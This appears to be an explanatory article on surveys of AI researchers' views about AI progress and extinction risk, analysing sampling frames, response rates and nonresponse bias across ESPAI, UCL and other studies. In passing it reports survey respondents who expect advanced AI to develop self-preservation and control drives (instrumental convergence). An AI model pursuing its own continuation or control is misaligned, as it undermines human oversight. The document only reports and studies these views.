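# Measuring what AI practitioners believe about progress and risk

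## What it means to measure what practitioners believe

AI practitioners are people who research, build or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a living. Governments, journalists and other researchers want to know what practitioners expect from the technology, chiefly how fast it will advance and how dangerous it will become. The evidence comes from surveys, votes and comments on internet forums, and public actions such as posting, resigning or signing a statement. All of it concerns what practitioners believe, and those beliefs may be wrong.

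Three figures seem to contradict one another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median respondent to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The research group AI Impacts has run this survey since 2016 among authors at leading AI venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that when a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, 3.4% gave answers that the paper classed as existential risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neel Nanda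 of DeepMind gave at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

All three figures can be true. The 5% is the median answer of a large group, the 3.4% is the share of a different group who chose a particular subject when they could write about only one, and the 10% comes from individuals who chose to speak.

### Belief, worry, attitude and stance

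A belief is a probability that someone would stand by, giving roughly the same number if asked again a week later or asked to bet on it. When the number concerns extinction or a comparable catastrophe, people in the field informally call it p(doom). Grace and colleagues asked for such a number directly, but their respondents may not all have had one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts reasonably uses this to argue that a few alarmed enthusiasts are not driving the result. But the lowest option for how much respondents had thought about the topic came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone in that position probably had no probability in mind until asked.

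When people are asked to name their main worry, they tend to give what comes to mind first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and mass unemployment a 90% chance may well write "jobs" when there is room for one answer. Naming a risk and rating it can therefore give very different numbers. Of the ESPAI respondents who rated a list of scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 8.8% in the UCL survey named misinformation as their main worry. Few people would conclude from the 8.8% that researchers are relaxed about false information, but the UCL team drew roughly that conclusion about extinction in an article for general readers, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The headline answer is that the survey suggests not, but the team had asked what worried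 people most, which leaves open how many were concerned about extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities faced the same choice between naming and rating when it asked about 1,450 British adults to write down the most likely causes of human extinction. Its report, *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), sensibly says that whether free recall or ratings work better depends on the research question.

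An attitude is a view about what people should do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% something faster. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to the UCL survey rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. In another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These percentages can't be converted into probabilities of catastrophe. Someone who puts the probability at 1% may want a great deal of caution because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% may want to hurry because they trust their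 rivals even less. Attitudes are also hard to compare across surveys. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result and the 35% from 2023 don't establish a trend, because the 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an option, and a comparison would also need the same kind of people in both samples.

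A public stance is a position that someone takes under their own name, and it may differ from what they privately believe. When it does, economists and political scientists call it preference falsification. With AI, this could mean understating or overstating concern. An employee may play down a fear to protect their job, and a campaigner may pick a number that will get attention. Axios reported that many readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, while the lab employees in The Jerusalem Post's story insisted that their concerns were sincere. Anonymous survey respondents rarely face that suspicion. Axios also reported that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, so even a sincere public number may not be a carefully considered probability.

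### What someone did to produce each data point

It helps to ask what people did to produce any given figure. In a survey, they responded to an invitation and answered a question someone else wrote. ESPAI 2023 respondents did so anonymously and for a $50 reward. Because the researchers sent the invitations, they know how many people didn't respond and can try to learn something about them. Some survey teams also question a fixed group, called a panel, repeatedly, which lets them see individuals change their minds.

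Forum data come from people who were already reading the forum and responded to a post with a click or a reply. Researchers call views, votes, comments, likes and reposts engagement, and several forums add up the votes into a score, called karma, for the post or its writer. An upvote may mean that the voter agrees with the post, or that they found it well argued, funny or worth showing to more people. Nobody knows how many readers had an opinion but did not respond, and a laboratory scientist using a pseudonym looks the same as an interested student.

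View counts are the weakest of these signals about practitioners in particular. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Grace and colleagues had found about 21,800 authors at six leading AI venues. If each of them had viewed the post a hundred times, they would account for about 2% of the views.

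Public statements come from people who chose to make their views public. Some wrote their own statements, while others signed a fixed text. In July 2026, for example, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A signature shows only that the signer could accept the text, and two people whose p(doom) estimates differ tenfold could both sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, explained his signature by saying that the statement helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. That reason concerns what other people know as much as his own forecast. It is even harder to infer the views of employees who did not sign, since they may have disagreed, disliked one phrase, or never seen the statement.

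The acts also differ in how much time or sacrifice they require. A like takes a second, a questionnaire takes perhaps 15 minutes, and a resignation can mean giving up a salary. An act that requires more is better evidence that the person means it, but a resignation doesn't give us a better idea of what the colleagues who stayed think.

### From a population to a headline figure

Surveys have the best-understood errors of the three because statisticians have been cataloguing them since the 1940s. They call the catalogue total survey error. *The total survey error framework*, in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides the errors into those in whom researchers talk to and those in what researchers learn from the conversation. ESPAI 2023 shows where both kinds occur.

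Measuring what practitioners believe starts with defining the target population, the whole group that a result should describe. It is unclear who counts as an "AI researcher". The term might or might not include a biologist who trains neural networks, or an engineer who keeps a laboratory's computers running. No complete list of such people exists, so survey researchers work from a sampling frame, an actual list of names. Grace and colleagues used people who had published in 2022 at any of six AI venues. That list leaves out an engineer at an AI company who never publishes, however much they know, but includes someone who helped with a single paper. Statisticians call this mismatch between the population and the frame "coverage error".

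The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 names, and 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15%. A low response rate causes nonresponse bias only if the people who answer differ, on the matter in question, from those who don't. At least one person is known to have stayed out because of his views. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them took an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts also acknowledges that views may draw people in, since those who work on AI safety are probably keener than most to take part. One refusal is not enough to show how large either effect is.

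Only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the main version of the extinction question, mostly because the team had divided respondents at random among three versions. Critics have sometimes read the low number as a sign that the rest skipped the question. Random assignment makes the result less precise but doesn't favour any opinion. The earlier drop, from 18,459 people invited to 2,778 respondents, could have biased the sample because people chose whether to take part.

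Answers can also contain errors because respondents misread a question, guess, or react to how it is presented. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's presentation rather than its content. Ambiguous questions make answers hard to interpret. The ESPAI question covers extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

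The last step is to turn the answers into a number. Some ESPAI respondents typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and the team subtracted 2023. Another 196 gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later. The team removed those answers, because the chance that an event has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. Forecasts of when something will happen need more work. As Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the analyst must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps call for judgement.

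The review *Total survey error* observes that estimating the separate components of error places heavy demands on a survey's design and that most surveys do not try. The margin of error in a press release normally covers only chance variation in who was sampled.

### Means, medians and large samples

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five researchers give extinction a probability of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the most worried researcher moves from 60% to 99%, the mean rises to 23.4% and the median stays at 5%. The ESPAI answers follow a similar pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave high numbers. The median also doesn't show how many people gave answers well above it. Between 38% and 51% of respondents,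 depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Another ESPAI question shows why neither number is a portrait of a typical researcher. It asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives these results from 2,704 responses:

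| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too. The medians add up to 75%, so together they cannot be any one person's forecast.

Collecting more answers makes both the mean and the median more stable, but it doesn't correct a sample in which some views are overrepresented. If 2,000 of 10,000 practitioners are very worried, and 30% of them answer a survey while only 10% of the others do, the researchers get 600 worried replies and 800 from everyone else. They then report that 43% of practitioners are very worried, instead of 20%. With ten times as many practitioners and the same response rates, the estimate would still be 43%, but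 the margin of error would shrink from about 2.6 percentage points to 0.8.

Something similar happened when researchers put an adapted version of the ESPAI extinction question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the self-selected audience as a likely reason for the gap between these answers and ESPAI's, along with changes to the question and its answer format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. An audience ten times larger would have given a better estimate of what people who attend such events think, but not of what AI authors think.

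### Evidence about AI and evidence about the profession

People quote these figures to argue that AI probably does carry a real chance of disaster, since those who know the technology best see one. They also quote them to make a separate point about the profession, that a large part of the field takes the risk seriously and anyone making policy or reporting on AI should know that.

As evidence about AI, the figures are only as good as practitioners' ability to forecast. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research with no known talent for prediction, and that the answers differ so widely that few can be close to the truth. Still, averages of many noisy guesses are sometimes accurate. AI Impacts adds that decisions rest on guesses anyway, since a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already betting on the size of the benefits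 and harms. It argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. That seems a good reason to consult researchers, but not to rely on them alone. Grace and colleagues themselves want the forecasts weighed alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists.

The answers do not have to be accurate to be evidence about the profession. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed or asserted that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey refutes that claim even if every probability in it is a poor forecast. O'Donovan and colleagues designed their survey to study the profession, and they criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They draw on work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people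 closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, and they argue that asking for probabilities hides this uncertainty. Their criticism applies to anyone who uses the 5% as a forecast, but it applies less to ESPAI as a description of the field, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers, which is very wide.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Some of that optimism may come from who goes into AI, since people seldom build a career on a technology they expect to fail. This optimism is part of the result if the survey is meant to describe the profession, but it distorts a forecast of AI, even with a response rate of 100%. Someone trying to forecast AI might learn more from twenty people with a good forecasting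 record than from 2,778 conference authors, though the twenty people's answers would not be reliable evidence of what conference authors think.

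## Deciding whom to ask

Anyone who surveys conference authors and then writes "AI researchers believe" or "the people building AI believe" is assuming that people outside the sampling frame would have answered in much the same way. For a percentage or a mean, a simple formula gives the coverage error when that assumption is wrong:

coverage error = share of the population missing from the frame × (average among those in the frame − average among those missing)

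Suppose a field has 20,000 practitioners, 1,000 of whom work at leading AI companies and never publish. If 80% of those 1,000 expect AI to automate AI research within five years, and 40% of the other 19,000 do, the figure for the whole field is 42%. A perfect survey of published authors would give 40%, and an error of two percentage points hardly matters. But if a government wants to know what staff at the leading companies expect, the same survey is wrong by 40 points, because it includes none of them. The size of the error depends on whose opinion is wanted, so someone has to settle that before a sampling frame can be judged.

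### Authors of published papers

Most large surveys of AI researchers start from lists of authors, because papers are public and often include email addresses. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. ESPAI used the same two conferences in 2022, then added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reused the 2023 list to ask whether AI systems could ever perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. The UCL team drew on a broader group, authors who had posted AI papers on arXiv, where researchers share papers before or without formal review.

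| Survey | Where the names came from | When | People contacted | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2018, plus 2015 authors who had taken part in a 2016 survey | September–October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | June–August 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | All 2022 authors at six venues | October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 |
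| Dreksler and colleagues | A random part of the ESPAI 2023 list | May 2024 | 9,407 | 582 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | A random part of the authors of AI papers on arXiv, January 2020 to February 2024 | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 |

The 2023 survey added four venues to the two surveyed in 2022, which could have skewed the comparison between the years, so Grace and colleagues checked whether authors from the old and new venues answered differently. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were about three months apart. For 34 of 36 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or replacing truck drivers, the gap was under seven months. For the automation of all occupations it was 6.3 years, but respondents as a whole put that event 93 years away. The new venues can explain very little of the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, from 2060 in the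 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years. Neither citation counts nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, so surveying more senior researchers would probably have produced a similar date.

Lists also go out of date. Dreksler and colleagues sent their invitations in May 2024 to people who had published in 2022, so they missed everyone whose first paper at these venues appeared in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn a great deal of attention to the field. The UCL team's publication window closed only four months before its survey began, but it opened in January 2020, so the list can include people who wrote one paper during a doctorate and have since left AI.

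The UCL frame differs from ESPAI's mainly by extending further beyond machine learning. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers from four arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) and found 165,226 different authors. They include scientists from other fields who apply AI methods and social scientists who study the technology. The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it. Even so, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

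Few respondents appear to be outsiders, even with a frame this wide. When asked how much their job involved AI, 75% said mostly, 20% said somewhat, and only 32 people said not at all. Many conference authors also post on arXiv, so the UCL and ESPAI frames must overlap a good deal. When the two surveys' results differ sharply, differences in the questions are a more likely cause than differences in whom they contacted.

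Surveys can also draw on the membership lists of learned societies. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. A membership list reaches people who identify with AI as a discipline, whether or not they published last year, but misses those who never joined. AAAI has also long covered logic, planning and other methods besides the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Members who built careers on those methods may be more inclined to doubt that neural networks will be enough, so the 76% is a safer guide to the views of AAAI's members than to those of people who train large models.

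### People who work on risk

Some teams want respondents who have already thought hard about AI's dangers, so they recruit them through fellowships, events and personal contacts. But people often join such groups because of the beliefs the survey is meant to measure.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in January 2025, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. The sample was 66% academics, 16% industry staff and 9% safety researchers, most of whom were ERA:AI fellows.

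Field found that respondents tended to hold one of two sets of beliefs. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those who saw AI as a tool knew fewer AI safety terms. Field asked about instrumental convergence, for example, which is the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. According to the paper's abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

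Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, but the mix of groups in the sample makes this hard to interpret. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. If the safety researchers also scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, ten of them in a sample of 111 would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity and scepticism were unrelated among the other respondents. The link may well be real, but testing it would mean looking for it among the academics alone.

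For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study of specialists in AI risk only. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants went through three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody took extra precautions, where "catastrophic" included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

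Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than experts in general. Their design may have added to this, because participants rated the severity only of risks in their own area. Someone who has spent years on AI-enabled cyberattacks probably chose the subject because it seemed serious. When all participants could choose three top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth, though it had ranked twentieth for severity. Both the questions and the raters differed, so the change can't be attributed to selection alone. For a regulator deciding which of 24 risks to study first, specialists are still the right people to ask, since few conference authors could say much about most of the risks. But the 10% figures are much weaker evidence of how worried AI practitioners are as a whole.

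In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading figures in work on catastrophic risk, polled attendees beforehand. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, 14 years earlier than the ESPAI 2023 date for HLMI. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because AGI in the summit poll meant automating more than 90% of jobs, while HLMI in ESPAI covers every task. Two years of fast progress must also explain some of it. The sampling frame surely contributed too, because people who expect AGI in 2090 are unlikely to choose careers in preventing an AI catastrophe.

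One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling them. The critic also objected that the organisers had presented the result as what leaders in the field think. The organisers replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk, that attendees had decided by vote which memos got attention, and that many had probably answered before reading any. When they published the results, they had also warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved special attention.

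The reply about the memos is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complaint about the guest list. If invitations depend partly on people's views, they will affect a poll of those views even if nobody reads anything beforehand. The poll is still useful to a donor who wants to know where this community would spend more money, because this community is the donor's target population. Someone who cites the 2033 date as the view of AI safety researchers in general needs to show that the uninvited ones agree.

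### Staff at the leading AI companies

These frames most often miss the people building the most advanced systems. Some publish at NeurIPS and so appear on ESPAI's list, but many others work on models that their employers treat as trade secrets, and no public directory lists them all. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that later surveys look specifically at researchers who develop frontier systems.

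For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at what the team called frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four more had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits and the rest of industry.

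Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers would do so. The team found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models and AI agents for science, and ten through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which people already interviewed suggest others. Researchers who never think about automated AI research had little chance of being invited. The team did include critics of the idea and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. This approach works well for collecting the range of arguments, but it can't show how common each one is, and Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

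The interviews are more informative about how the two workplaces differ. Every participant at a frontier company was familiar with scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development, and said that colleagues discussed them regularly. Academics had often given them little thought. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics' views varied more and several saw major obstacles.

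Participants had several explanations for the divide:

- People inside the companies have watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail.
- Believers in fast progress are more likely to leave academia for a company.
- Companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate.
- Academia rewards criticism, and one doctoral student warned that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion there risks being taken for a crank.

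If company staff know things that outsiders don't, their forecasts deserve extra weight as evidence about AI, but if the companies mostly recruit believers, the difference reflects hiring. Twenty-five interviews can't separate the explanations, and all of them may be partly true. Someone who only wants to find out what company staff believe doesn't need to settle the cause, because under each explanation a survey made up mostly of academics will miss those beliefs.

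In Severin Field's earlier survey, only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. They and the AAAI members were similarly sceptical, unlike the company researchers who saw a clear path ahead. Within Field's sample, the safety researchers were also much more likely than the academics to think existing methods could produce AGI.

ESPAI offers some evidence the other way, since its industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction. But its "industry" group includes staff at any company, from AI developers to banks, and people in industry were less likely to respond, so the comparison can't show what staff at five particular companies think. Company staff probably expect AI to automate AI research sooner than author surveys suggest, but nobody knows how much sooner.

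A survey team could build a better sampling frame from the reports that companies publish with new models, which sometimes credit hundreds of contributors by name. This list would leave out recent hires and anyone the company chose not to credit, but it would cover many people who never write a conference paper. Former staff are easier to reach and freer to talk, but they are a risky substitute for current staff because some of them quit over the issues a survey would ask about.

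### Researchers in China

Surveys also greatly underrepresent researchers in China. In the UCL survey, 8% of those who gave a country worked in China and 11% in the United Kingdom, though China has far more AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English and drew their names from papers in English. People may also be more willing to answer a university in their own country. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents doing research in China that they dropped those answers from their comparison of trust in national militaries. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

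ESPAI's figures can mislead here because Grace and colleagues report many results by where respondents took their first degree. Of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts they compared by region, 39% took that degree in Asia. That group includes Chinese graduates who now work in California, and Indian, Japanese and Korean graduates wherever they work, so the figure tells us little about how many respondents work in Beijing or Shenzhen.

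It is unclear whether the gap makes forecasts earlier or later. ESPAI respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, which suggests that more Chinese respondents would make the forecast earlier. But a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away, and that Chinese companies care mostly about applications. One professor's impression is weak evidence about a whole country, and it may not conflict with the survey result. Someone can expect machines to match human workers fairly soon without expecting them to improve themselves explosively, and people who studied in Asia and then moved abroad may think differently from those who stayed.

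There is more evidence on governance. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of competition between the US and China over AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from China averaged 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those with one from Europe. Graduates of Chinese universities also trusted Chinese technology companies more than graduates of American universities did. A survey with few respondents in China may therefore mislead someone planning an international agreement more than someone who only wants to know when HLMI will arrive.

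### Matching the frame to the decision

Anyone planning a survey, or deciding whether to rely on one, can work through four steps.

1. Name the decision that the answer is meant to inform.
2. Name the population whose views bear on that decision.
3. List who in that population the frame leaves out.
4. Say which way leaving them out probably pushes the result, and what evidence supports that guess.

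AI researchers may not be the right people to ask every question about AI, but they seem such an obvious choice that this second step is the easiest to skip. Suppose an ethics committee wants to know how likely it is that AI systems will have feelings, the subject Dreksler and colleagues studied. The authors on ESPAI's list know how the systems work, but they may lack the theories that specialists in consciousness use. Their median estimate of the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience was 10%, compared with 25% among the American public, but that difference doesn't show that they understand consciousness better. Surveying more conference authors wouldn't supply the missing expertise. The researchers themselves rated the expertise of neuroscientists and psychologists highly on this question, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying them and philosophers of mind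 as well.

For example, suppose a government is deciding whether AI companies must report how much of their own research AI systems are doing. Technical staff at a handful of companies are best placed to see such automation coming, but ESPAI's 2023 frame leaves out any of them who did not publish at one of six venues in 2022. Judging by the interviews, those left out expect automation sooner than academics do, so the published forecasts are probably later than what company staff expect. Because the missing people make up much of the target population, the error could be nearly as large as the gap between their forecasts and those of the surveyed authors. The government should ask company staff directly, even if it can reach only a few dozen, and use the large author survey to see whether the rest of the field agrees.

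A foundation deciding whether to fund AI safety courses for doctoral students needs to survey a different population, and it hardly matters if the sample leaves out company staff. An author list covers students and supervisors fairly well but omits new students who haven't published yet. In Severin Field's survey, 70% of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The share among all doctoral students may well be higher, because new students have had less time to come across the term.

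## Estimating how far non-respondents would change the result

Even when a sampling frame lists exactly the right people, most of them don't answer. About 15% of the authors whom Grace and colleagues reached in 2023 took part in ESPAI. The response rate was 6.2% for Dreksler and colleagues' survey on subjective experience in AI systems, and about 4% for the UCL survey. Anyone who uses these results has to judge how much the views of non-respondents might differ from those of respondents.

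### Counting the answers

The three response rates are not quite comparable, because the teams counted differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their UCL survey, which is the share of people invited who started the questionnaire. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 after checking consent forms. AI Impacts uses the 4,260 when it contrasts the UCL survey's 4% with the 15% for its own survey, ESPAI, although the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. ESPAI's rate is still much higher when the counting is consistent.

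| Survey | Opened or started | Reached the end | Counted in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 17.7% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | – | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| UCL | 7.6% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

The UCL team paid nothing. Dreksler and colleagues paid $50, as ESPAI did, used part of ESPAI's list and also kept the topic out of the invitation. Fewer than half as many people answered, so payment and a vague invitation can't fully explain ESPAI's higher rate. For ESPAI, Grace's team also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and estimated that it took about 16 minutes, while Dreksler's survey on subjective experience took a median of 30. Some of the authors Dreksler's team invited may also have been tired of AI surveys, since ESPAI had invited them seven months earlier.

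Low response rates are common in large online surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. ESPAI's response rate was good by that standard, but that doesn't make its answers representative.

### What a low response rate allows

Suppose a team invites 1,000 practitioners and 150 answer. Of these, 60 (40%) are "concerned", meaning that they give AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. (In ESPAI 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.) From the answers alone, the team can conclude only that between 6% and 91% of the 1,000 are concerned. The low figure assumes that none of the 850 non-respondents is concerned, which leaves 60 people, and the high figure assumes that all of them are, which makes 910.

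A higher response rate would narrow the range of possible results, but slowly. Some medical journals want at least 60% of those invited to have answered before they will publish a survey. If 60% answer and 40% of them hold a given view, the true share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 24% to 64%. If 90% answer, with the same 40% holding that view, the true share would be between 36% and 46%.

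This range shows only how large the error could be. If people ignored the invitation because they were on holiday or because a spam filter caught it, the 850 probably hold much the same mix of views as the 150. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies designed to measure the bias itself, some of which compared respondents with non-respondents using records that covered both. The US National Academies report that this collection showed very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. Working harder to get more answers therefore won't necessarily reduce bias. It can increase bias if it mostly brings in more of the people who were already overrepresented, as a reminder that mentioned the dangers of AI might do.

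Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, add that nonresponse error commonly varies more between estimates within one survey than between surveys. It therefore makes little sense to call ESPAI as a whole biased or unbiased. A researcher's willingness to answer is probably only weakly related to when they expect robots to fold laundry, but it could be more strongly related to whether they think human extinction is a sensible thing to ask about.

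### If concerned researchers answer more often

A more useful calculation assumes that concerned people are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. To undo the imbalance, the analyst counts each reply from an unconcerned person *k* times:

true share = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*k*)

With *k* = 1.5, the true share is 31%, because the 60 concerned respondents in the example would come from about 308 concerned practitioners, and the 90 others from about 692 unconcerned ones. The table shows what different values of *k* imply when 15% of people answer. The last two columns come from an identity explained below.

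| *k* | Concerned people who answer | Others who answer | True share concerned | Correlation between answering and being concerned | Random answers that would be as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 12% | 18% | 50% | −0.08 | 25 |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% | 0 | no bias |
| 1.5 | 19.5% | 13% | 31% | 0.08 | 25 |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% | 0.15 | 8 |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% | 0.24 | 3 |

The top row covers the opposite case, in which concerned people are less likely to answer, perhaps because they distrust such surveys or are too busy working on the problem.

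The response rate doesn't appear in the formula. If *k* is 1.5, the true share is 31% whether 5% or 50% of people answered. But a high response rate limits how large *k* can be. If 90% of people answered and 40% of those were concerned, then concerned people were at most about 1.2 times as likely to answer, even if every concerned person answered. With a 15% response rate, *k* could be as high as 10.

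ESPAI's median is more sensitive to *k* than it appears. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 5% chance, and the median was 5%. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up slightly less than half of all authors, and the true median would be below 5%. But it might only drop to 3% or 2%, and few policies depend on that difference.

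By the same arithmetic, nonresponse is unlikely to explain why the UCL survey and ESPAI seem to disagree. In the UCL survey, 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry. The true share would be 6.6% if such people were half as likely as others to respond, and 1.7% if they were twice as likely, so few researchers would name existential risk first in either case.

### Why thousands of answers can be worth 25

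In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng set out an identity that shows why a large number of answers protects so little against non-response bias. Its derivation uses two numbers for each person in the population. *R* is 1 if the person answered and 0 if not, so its average is *f*, the fraction of the population that answered. *Y* is 1 if the person is concerned and 0 if not.

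1. *R* × *Y* is 1 only for concerned people who answered, so the share of respondents who are concerned is the average of *R* × *Y*, divided by *f*.
2. The error is that share minus the true share, which is the average of *Y*. It can be written as (average of *R* × *Y* − *f* × average of *Y*) / *f*.
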